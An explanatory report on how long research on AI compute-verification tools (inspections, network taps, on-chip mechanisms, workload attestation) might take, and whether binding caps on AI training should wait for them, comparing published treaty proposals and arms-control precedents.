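# Research timelines for AI verification tools as a condition for binding limits

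## What AI limits would restrict and how compliance could be checked

Several research groups have proposed that states agree on binding limits to AI development, meaning restrictions that a state or company has a duty to keep. A common proposal is a cap on how much computing anyone may use to train a single AI model. A state that accepts such a cap holds back its own AI industry, so it will want verification, meaning ways to check that its rivals are keeping to the cap too. Many of the tools for this are still prototypes, so governments that want a verified cap have to ask how long the remaining research will take and whether the cap should wait for it.

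In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to the text thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they also wrote that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

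Arms control treaties differ in whether they provide for checks on compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the program (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Under the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, by contrast, Washington and Moscow exchanged data and inspected each other's sites.

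### What a cap would count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers to make the model more capable. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both happen on AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic that models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparing them. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, which have heavy power supply and cooling, and connect them into clusters that can work together on one job.

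Most chips that run inference can also train models, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) So if an owner says that a cluster only runs inference, an inspector often can't tell whether that is true by looking at the hardware.

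The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP at which a rule starts to apply. Some proposals also set thresholds in FLOP per second, which limit how fast a cluster can be, regardless of what its owner uses it for.

An illustrative limit is a cap of 10^26 FLOP on any training run. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At this rate, a run at the cap takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a month's work for 100,000 H100s or nine and a half months for 10,000. This cap is within the range that people have proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a specific level: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Three of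 the four also set a lower level at which monitoring or licensing would begin.

A cap of this kind lets owners keep their chips but restricts what they do with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, describes a blunter alternative, ensuring that nobody has the necessary chips at all. That would be much simpler to check, because most of the difficulty in verification comes from letting chips keep running for permitted work.

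### Why the rules count computing

Governments worry about what a model can do, and MIRI describes a FLOP count as a useful but imperfect proxy for that. The argument for using it is that the alternatives are harder to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough. Algorithms and data are no easier to check, since anyone can copy them and they take up almost no space. Computing power is easier to check because it depends on physical hardware. Training a leading model takes a great deal of it, in large buildings with large power supplies, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would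 mean prying into much more of the economy.

Some people in the industry would still prefer to limit capability more directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published the same curve for Anthropic, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could keep to a loss limit and still make the model more capable at that stage. A foreign verifier would also need access to the model, or would have to take the lab's word for the figure, whereas an inspector can count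 chips.

Compute thresholds become outdated. Better algorithms reduce the computing that a given capability requires, so a threshold meant to cover that capability has to be lowered over time, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. Better chips and methods for training across slow connections also let a developer fit the same training run into smaller or more scattered facilities. A verification tool that takes five years to build therefore has to work at the threshold in force in the fifth year, which will probably be lower and harder to enforce than the one its designers started with.

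### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of what a verifier, the party checking compliance, would have to establish. The paper calls the party being checked the prover. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, which fits the 10^26 example well.

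Checking compliance can be divided into two tasks. The verifier must check that the computing an owner has declared is what the owner says it is and complies with the rule, and that no large amount of computing has gone undeclared. The owner of a known data center may have left a job out of the records, or there may be a cluster the verifier doesn't know about. If both checks succeed, all large uses of computing are declared and comply with the rule, so there are no large violations.

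Cheaters will exploit the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known data centers does little to stop a state that can hide another one. Small gaps can also add up, for example if a developer combines unreported time on known chips with a modest hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for this, such as running each check at half the treaty's threshold.

For a cap of 10^26 FLOP the verifier would have to confirm roughly the following:

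1. The list of clusters is complete. Nobody controls an unreported cluster, or a scattered collection of chips, that could carry out a run above the cap.
2. Each declared training run happened as recorded, with the stated code, data and number of operations, and produced the stated model.
3. The operations in each run come to less than 10^26, including any earlier training of the same model. Otherwise a developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 and resume the next morning under a new name.
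4. Chips that the owner reports as doing inference, weather forecasting or nothing at all were not training.
5. Nobody assembled a prohibited run out of pieces at several sites or companies, each below the cap.

The fourth claim is harder to verify at companies with more chips, because a violation can take up a smaller share of their chip time. A company with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run at the cap would use about 8% of them. At a company with a million H100s, the same run would use less than 1%. A method that can account for 95% of chip time would catch the violation at the smaller company but could miss it at the larger one.

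Not every agreement would need the whole list. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives narrower examples of claims to check in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that certain chips are doing only inference, that they are running a model that has passed particular tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo also says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. The political side is at an early stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by authors in China and the West, examines how governance goals could become concrete, checkable claims. It concludes that practical arrangements still need research, testing and talks with the authorities.

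### The tools

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover both halves of the problem on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

- On-chip security features: functions built into the AI chips make them keep trustworthy records of what they ran.
- Network taps: devices on the data cables record a sample of the traffic between chips, and the verifier compares it with the declared work.
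- Analog sensors: power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked in total, and the verifier re-runs samples of the declared work to see whether it accounts for that total.
- Whistleblower programs: employees get a protected and perhaps paid way to report violations.
- Interviews: the verifier questions staff and looks for stories that do not fit together.
- National intelligence: states use informants, intercepted signals and hacking, with or without the other side's cooperation.

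The layers are designs that Baker and colleagues based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until there is substantial further progress. The three that rely on people could start much sooner, and large AI projects involve many people (Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models). It is unclear how well these layers would work, because a government might confine a secret project to a small, carefully watched team. Automating AI research would make the necessary team even smaller.

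The technical and administrative tools can be sorted into four groups by what someone would have to set up, which is useful for judging timing.

Declarations are owners' reports of what AI chips they have, where the chips are and what large jobs they ran. They give the verifier claims to check in both halves of the problem, but they prove nothing by themselves because an owner who is cheating will leave things out.

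Inspectors visit sites to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They mainly check what owners have declared, but they can also look for undeclared clusters if they have the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice.

Workload attestation is technical evidence of which program and model a chip or cluster ran, for instance from network taps or from rerunning part of the work. It covers declared workloads and unreported jobs inside known data centers.

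On-chip mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report or restrict the chip's use. They mostly help check declared computing, but a chip that reports its location or stops working without a renewed license would also be hard to use in a hidden cluster.

The families differ greatly in maturity. MIRI thinks inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology, given an agreement that lets them in. Workload attestation is much less developed. In August 2026 Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, while the startup Lucid Computing was running a testbed on racks inside a research cluster. Even a finished version would leave undeclared computing resources unchecked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes to fingerprint all the traffic in and out of a data center, places them fully outside its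 scope.

### Gates, parallel work and limits that come first

A gate is a rule that limits begin only when verification tools meet a stated standard. Suppose states sign a treaty in 2027 that includes a 10^26 cap and a gate. Developers may keep training above the cap until, say, a joint panel certifies that inspectors can confirm all five claims. How long that takes depends on which tools the standard requires. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for verification built into hardware ranged from two years to total impossibility, so if the standard required it, the cap might take effect in 2029 or never.

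States could instead develop the tools in parallel with limits. The cap would take effect on a date that doesn't depend on the research, perhaps in a looser form, and governments would tighten it as tools become available. Research delays would leave the cap less well policed for a while but would not postpone it.

The third option is to impose limits first and rely on whatever checks exist, which can be expensive. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then let the data centers restart. Missing tools would still cause losses under this arrangement, but these would fall on the owners and users of the idle chips, who would have a strong reason to fund the research.

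Companies have also proposed conditions that work in the opposite direction from a gate, which delays limits until verification tools are ready. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under their scheme, a missing safeguard would delay more capable AI.

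Negotiators can also narrow a limit to what they can verify. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union had offered three. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026) recounts this history in *Proving the Negative* and stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not figures from technical experts. In his reference case for AI, which is less demanding than a cap, the United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold in advance and let each other monitor them, but both could keep building.

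## What it means for a verification tool to be ready

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives a range of expert estimates for hardware verification, from two years to never, but the experts may not all have been answering the same question. "Ready in two years" is meaningless without five specifics: the claim to check, the scale, the opponent's resources, the error the parties will tolerate, and the starting date and funding. Changing any of these can turn a tool usable today into an unsolved problem.

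### What an estimate has to specify

Whether network taps are ready depends on the claim they are meant to check. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers them most viable on the links between a data center and the outside world, which carry relatively little traffic. Taps there would add less than 0.01% to the data center's upfront cost. They could help a verifier confirm that a site isn't taking part in a training run spread over several sites, but they would reveal much less about a run that stays inside the building. To check for such a run, the verifier would have to tap the far heavier traffic between the chips, which Cankaya expects to require a phased ramp-up.

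Scale can matter just as much. Confidential computing lets a chip run a job in a protected area and sign a statement about which code and model it loaded. This works today, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, current versions typically aren't suitable for large-scale training, or for inference with the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes of memory.

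Whether a tool is ready also depends on who might try to defeat it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. A company that wants to avoid licensing costs would mostly attack the software, for instance by modifying firmware or rearranging its workloads. A well-resourced group could also extract secret keys by measuring a chip's power draw. A state could open chips in a laboratory and edit their circuits, although Ansari thinks that doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory. A tool that is ready for use with companies may therefore still be untested against states. For example, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative settings, but Ansari found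 no systematic tests against owners who disguise their work.

Tolerating some error can make a tool much cheaper. Suppose a verifier wants to stop chips from communicating through hidden channels, such as fluctuations in their power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues for accepting a leak of a few kilobits per second, which is too little to keep chips synchronized in ordinary large-scale training. Defenses that allow this leak are far cheaper and quicker to scale than defenses that must prevent all leakage.

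A high miss rate can also be acceptable if the verifier can check repeatedly. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, includes a simulated device that hides some training among inference jobs. One round of random sampling catches the device about 46% of the time. If the rounds are independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.54^10, or about 0.2%. False accusations also accumulate over repeated checks, and for some tools their rate is unknown. Ansari found no published study of the false positive rate for detecting training from power consumption.

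Finally, a research timeline needs a starting point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that one version of a FlexHEG could likely be designed and tested in less than two years. A FlexHEG is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and checks or restricts what the chip does. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEGs among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the two years begin only when someone staffs the project. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that about 15 engineers work full-time on verification worldwide.

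### From a working principle to a fleet of data centers

People who say that a tool "works" may have any of these stages in mind:

1. Working principle: somebody shows, on paper or in an algorithm, how evidence could distinguish compliance from cheating.
2. Laboratory demonstration: the designers get the tool working on equipment and workloads that they chose themselves.
3. Pilot on live hardware: the tool runs in an operating cluster, alongside users' real jobs.
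4. Attacked pilot: a red team, meaning specialists whose job is to defeat the system, tries to cheat without detection.
5. Fleet deployment: owners install the tool in every data center that the agreement covers, and the verifier confirms that they installed it properly.

One verification tool combines network taps with recomputation. The verifier re-runs random samples of the declared work on a separate server and checks whether the results match the traffic that the taps recorded. The principle is fairly well developed, since researchers have published algorithms, such as DiFR, that can compare two runs even though identical jobs may produce slightly different numbers. Amodo's one-rack pilot combines taps with DiFR, and Milton, who runs the company, describes it as a pilot for verifying inference. The tool is therefore somewhere between the laboratory and live hardware for one type of workload,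 and a red team has yet to test it.

Amodo has also published a status review of the approach. It wrote the review for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, and graded 17 engineering workstreams. *Fides* gives the totals as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one of them must be wrong. The grades of individual workstreams are a safer guide, and between them *Fides* and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* report twelve:

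| Amodo's grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for inference that does not reproduce exactly |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation server; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; detectors for hidden signals |
| Not started | Red-teaming of recomputation; new types of tap and bandwidth limits; reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic |
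| Uncertain | Memory wipes, which prove that a rack has kept no hidden data |

Four of the other five are hardware jobs, such as optical taps and shielding, and the fifth is adapting recomputation to frontier models.

The algorithms are more developed than nearly everything needed to install, secure and attack a complete system. This limits how much time can be saved by doing the work in parallel. A red team can test components early, but it can't attack the whole system until someone has built it, and if the attack succeeds, the designers have to go back a stage or two. An estimated date for the first pilot therefore gives little idea of when a treaty could rely on the tool.

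### A pilot built to be attacked

Lucid Computing wants to get a complete system through the fourth stage within 18 months. Its testbed is inside a government-funded European research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute controls the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. The two agree on publication rules before testing begins, so that failures are published too.

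The first configuration is small, with two servers of eight H100 chips each. Lucid is adding equipment to check claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. On each server, a control board starts before the main processor, verifies the firmware and signs measurements of power use. Confidential-computing functions attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card restricts and measures traffic without storing its contents. Another machine in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of the operator's declared jobs, then issues a receipt cryptographically linked to the previous ones.

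The red team will try to replace firmware through debugging ports and memory chips, forge attestations, falsify power readings, route data through covert channels and tamper with the equipment physically. Lucid has set these acceptance targets:

- The estimate of computing from power use is within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
- The system detects an unauthorized change in the chips' location.
- It detects network traffic above the approved thresholds.
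- Lucid fixes every vulnerability rated high or critical that turns up in the test cycle.

For a company with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error amounts to 3.65 million chip-days a year, more than the 2.9 million that a run at the example cap of 10^26 FLOP needs. Random errors would mostly cancel out across so many chips, but an owner who found a way to lower every reading by 10% could hide a whole prohibited run from the power meters. Lucid's other evidence might still reveal the run, which is a good reason to test the system as a whole.

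How demanding the target for vulnerabilities is depends on the testers' skill. Milton thinks red-teaming these tools requires nation-state-level experience in offensive and defensive cybersecurity, so an intelligence agency might still compromise a system that withstood one institute's attacks.

Lucid acknowledges that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices and assuring their installation. The testbed will measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them, and it can't check undeclared chips. If the 18 months began in the summer of 2026, Lucid would finish around the start of 2028 with a pilot that had been tested with attacks, published results and an open design that others could scale up. That would be real progress, but a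 government that planned to start enforcing a cap after those 18 months would not have a verification tool ready for it.

### Published ratings and why they differ

Two surveys rate a wide range of verification mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart, writing at MIRI, reviewed the literature and talked to experts, and they describe their feasibility estimates as rough. They considered the most demanding opponent, a well-resourced state. Ansari reviewed papers from 2022 to 2026 and sorted 20 mechanisms into categories adapted from engineering's technology readiness levels. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari rated the most advanced version of each mechanism on public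 record and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) draws on precedents to propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. A level 1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and uses API access to models and some non-public information. Level 2 takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and records of how the company allocated its computing. Level 3 lasts several years, and auditors can examine anything of concern. These are the lengths of the audits, not research timelines. Level 4 adds short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. As Ansari quotes them, Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

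| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Ansari (2026) | Brundage and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center inspections | Possible immediately, given access | Currently deployable | Short-notice inspections at level 4, not yet feasible |
| Interviews with staff | Likely effective, with strong precedent | – | Included at level 2 |
| Classifying workloads from power use and similar signals | Likely difficult against a state; more feasible with temporary access to code | Currently deployable with cooperative owners; near-term against evasion | – |
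| Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips | Likely possible with minor changes to existing technology | Near-term for external limits; speculative if built into chips | – |
| Location reports from chips | Likely need better chip security | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | – |
| Attestation through confidential computing | Minimal versions soon; may not withstand a state | Requires R&D for use in governance | Hardware attestation at level 4, not yet feasible |
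| Re-running or proving declared training | Needs a data center that both sides trust, "a tall order" | Requires R&D | – |
| FlexHEG | One version in under two years, then retrofit | Requires R&D; strong physical security could take several years | – |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | – | Requires R&D: 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | – |
| AI systems that refuse to violate agreements | A few years for current systems; perhaps extremely hard for future ones | – | – |
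| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | – | Speculative | – |

Many of the disagreements disappear once the conditions are stated. Scher and Thiergart had in mind inspectors visiting a data center and counting chips, which is possible today. Brundage and colleagues can also be right, because no organization yet exists that can arrive at short notice, take hardware apart and outwit a company trying to deceive it. On bandwidth, Ansari rates limits inside the chip much worse than limits on the cables outside, and Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on inspectors having physical access to the equipment.

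The two FlexHEG entries are harder to compare. Scher and Thiergart estimated the time needed to design and test a version that owners could add to existing chips. Ansari takes the "several years" from the designers of FlexHEGs, who were discussing high standards of physical security and expected early versions to compromise on them. The figure for counting FLOP on the chip comes from Aarne and colleagues, who assumed that leading chip firms would do the work. It is the only figure in the table that includes the time a mechanism takes to spread.

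Ansari's top rating, "currently deployable", is generous because it requires only a functional prototype. A tool could earn it before a red team has tested it and long before anyone has installed it in a large data center. Agreement between the two surveys isn't independent confirmation, because both rely on the same few earlier papers about chip security. Neither set of ratings comes from building a system and trying to break it, so results from testbeds, even small ones, deserve more weight.

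Scher and Thiergart believe that verification of many agreements is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, although they also say that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research. Both can be true because access can often substitute for technology. A state that lets foreign inspectors into its data centers has less need for chips with built-in verification features. When verification will be ready therefore depends partly on how much intrusion the parties will accept.

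### How much certainty is enough

Arms control negotiators have long had to decide how good verification must be. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told US senators considering the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Nitze called this "effective" verification, and earlier US officials had used "adequate" for much the same idea. This standard allows small violations to go undetected as long as they don't add up to a militarily significant one. A standard that required catching practically every violation would be far harder to meet.

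Ansari applies similar reasoning to chips. Governance hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and if a state attacks its own chips, inspectors should be able to find evidence afterward. The hardware does not have to be impossible to break into, and some experts who consider hardware verification impossible may be asking for chips that no state could defeat.

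The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses numbers to define adequate verification. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into bomb components within weeks. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first.

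Measurement alone cannot always meet even these goals. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds seals, cameras and inspections instead of waiting for perfect measurements. An AI verifier whose power meters are off by 10% could similarly add other checks.

For the example cap, the significant quantity would be 10^26 FLOP. The detection time would depend on the size of the cluster. An owner with 100,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in a month, so an annual audit might find it eleven months after it ended, and by then the owner could have copied the model anywhere. With 10,000 chips, the run would take more than nine months, so the verifier would have that long to detect it.

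Suppose each check has the 46% chance of detection from the *Fides* simulation. With monthly checks, the verifier would have nine chances to detect the run on the smaller cluster and a 99.6% probability of catching it before it ended. On the larger cluster, the verifier would have only one chance, with a 46% probability of detection. Weekly checks would raise that to about 91%. The same tool could be adequate for one site and inadequate for another, and in this case more frequent checks would solve the problem without new research.

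This arithmetic is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats each check as independent. A cheater who has found a reliable way to fool the tool will fool it every week. Repeating a check makes up for unlucky sampling but not for a design flaw, so a figure like 99.6% isn't justified for a tool that nobody has tried to fool.

The nuclear numbers are also more stable. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from one decade to the next, whereas a compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve. If negotiators lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP, the significant quantity falls to about 290,000 chip-days, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s can use in three days. Weekly checks would then be too slow to stop such a run, even though the tool worked as well as before.

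## How published plans order verification and limits

Anyone drafting a cap on AI training has to decide which tools inspectors need on the first day and which can come later. The published plans differ more on this than on the technology. None of the plans below delays its first limit until a complete verification system exists. A group at Oxford comes closest to setting such a condition, but it assesses what states could verify and gives no start date for a cap.

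### Building the equipment first

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics and did not count on speculative advances. They thought existing hardware was enough to check some agreements, but that others would need major investment in new equipment.

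Under one scheme they describe, builders would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centers that the agreement covers. The parties would also set up a separate data center, which each of them has verified, to run computations on confidential material without exposing it. An American company could then have evidence about a training run checked there without revealing the model's parameters to China. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful about building such a facility. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, so they may differ more in how much effort they assume than in their views on the engineering.

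Harack and colleagues argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. This suggests an order in which governments pay for verification equipment, install it, and then sign the limits it can be used to verify. A cautious government could easily refuse to sign any limits until the equipment is installed, but it could instead sign one of the agreements that can be verified with existing hardware while engineers develop what the others need.

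The forecast depends on when serious efforts begin. Tom Milton estimates that about 15 engineers work full-time on verification worldwide, so it is hard to argue that serious efforts began when the report came out in July 2025. If they begin in early 2027, and "a few years" means three to five, the system would be ready between 2030 and 2032.

The forecast also applies only to data centers. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles, but a cap on training doesn't depend on such rules.

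### A deal in 2029, with a stopgap

Plan A, the recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, begins with a 2029 deal between the United States and China to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at practically everything. Companies in several countries then make all their AI research public and approach superintelligence slowly, reaching it in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put its arrival at 2030 in the same scenario if the two governments fail to act. They do not expect governments to carry out the plan, so 2029 is not a forecast of when limits will start.

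Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a process in which the two governments first find the chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the governments would trace the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move the chips into licensed data centers, called whitesites, which the other side's auditors may inspect. Technology to monitor the whitesites would take one to two years to get ready, according to the blog, whose author recently recommended grants to organizations building it.

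That is the shortest forecast for a whole system in any of these plans, and it looks optimistic about when inspectors could rely on the equipment. Lucid Computing has allowed 18 months to build and attack a system on two servers. Amodo reviewed the engineering for Plan A and graded the red-teaming of recomputation as not started. One to two years might be enough for a working product if governments paid for a crash program, but equipping every whitesite and giving skilled attackers time to try to break the equipment would presumably take longer.

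When the research starts matters more than whether it takes one year or two. If the work had begun in earnest in July 2026, it would end between mid-2027 and mid-2028, in time for a deal in 2029. If governments pay for it only after they sign the deal, the equipment will arrive in 2030 or 2031. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal.

Plan A starts with a crude, rushed stopgap deal that the two countries gradually turn into a mature regime, according to *total research transparency would be nice*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first restrictions would therefore start before the best verification tools exist. If the tools were late, the countries would have to rely on the stopgap for longer.

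The plan depends on some large assumptions, several of which the commentary *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* sets out:

- Fear of uncontrolled superintelligence becomes stronger than the wish for national advantage.
- Dangerous AI continues to need a great deal of computing, so that a breakthrough in algorithms doesn't let a small cluster train it.
- Secret projects are slower and weaker than legal ones, and easier to detect.
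- Inspectors can prove, continuously and in several countries, that a data center is running only permitted inference and no hidden training.

The last of these is a question about tools, which the commentary calls unsettled. It is also the easier of two verification tasks. Inspectors at an inference-only site need only detect whether any training occurs, because all training there is a violation. At a site permitted to train, they must also determine how large each run was and what it produced. A regime that began with inference-only sites could postpone these harder checks, but it would have to forbid training at those sites in the meantime.

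### Limits on the first day

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put limits into effect using whatever checks are available. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any concentration of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

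At the speed assumed earlier for the 10^26 example, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner below the chip limit could hardly break the outright ban. The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. Small owners could therefore do runs that legally need approval without any inspector on the premises, and the treaty would need other ways to detect those runs.

Before the first day, the coalition needs a good idea of where the chips are and inspectors with a right to enter. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of sites that another party finds suspicious. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which would later let owners do more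 with their chips with fewer inspections.

If the tools arrived late, the cap would stay in force, but chip owners would have to accept more inspectors and might have to give up uses of their chips that nobody could yet distinguish from training.

Scher and three co-authors give several reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments have to police inference as well as training, which requires more invasive controls. Chips continue to spread, and a government that grasps how much AI matters may build a secret facility.

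They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend holds, a government that waits two years for better tools will have to monitor clusters one-ninth the size, and one that waits five years will have to monitor clusters 1/243 the size.

The draft treaty restricts research on AI algorithms as well as training. No device in a data center can check compliance with the research restriction, so states would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to watch researchers with the relevant skills. The draft puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. The treaty depends on these human methods working, even if the verification hardware is finished on time.

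"At once" also needs qualification. The paper concedes that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and it offers a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full agreement. In that version, the strict cap would take effect only once governments support it. The full treaty would remain in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades.

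The Oxford report, Plan A and the MIRI draft all treat data centers as something governments can police. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent opinions would be, because Scher had a part in two of the documents, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, commented on the MIRI draft.

### What governments have scheduled

Official efforts have dates for talks and frameworks, but not for verification tools. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the summit. Washington had issued no parallel statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* discussed the coming talks. The two governments had not both announced a dialogue, so they were still some way from agreeing on which devices an inspector may connect to a server.

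The joint paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, is meant to prepare for such talks. It covers three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. The abstract gives no first limit or date. The paper's most useful contribution on timing is its attention to research that both countries can trust. If American or Chinese engineers build a tool alone, the other country's engineers will want to take it apart before their government relies on it. Plans that count only the time to build a tool omit this inspection, which joint work from the start could shorten.

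At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should include "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

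Diplomats have until November 2027 to agree on a framework, and they could meet that deadline with one that contains no cap, before a working network tap exists anywhere. Verifying a risk also differs from verifying compliance. For example, a testing regime might establish that a model can help an attacker break into computers without establishing whether its developer had secretly trained another model.

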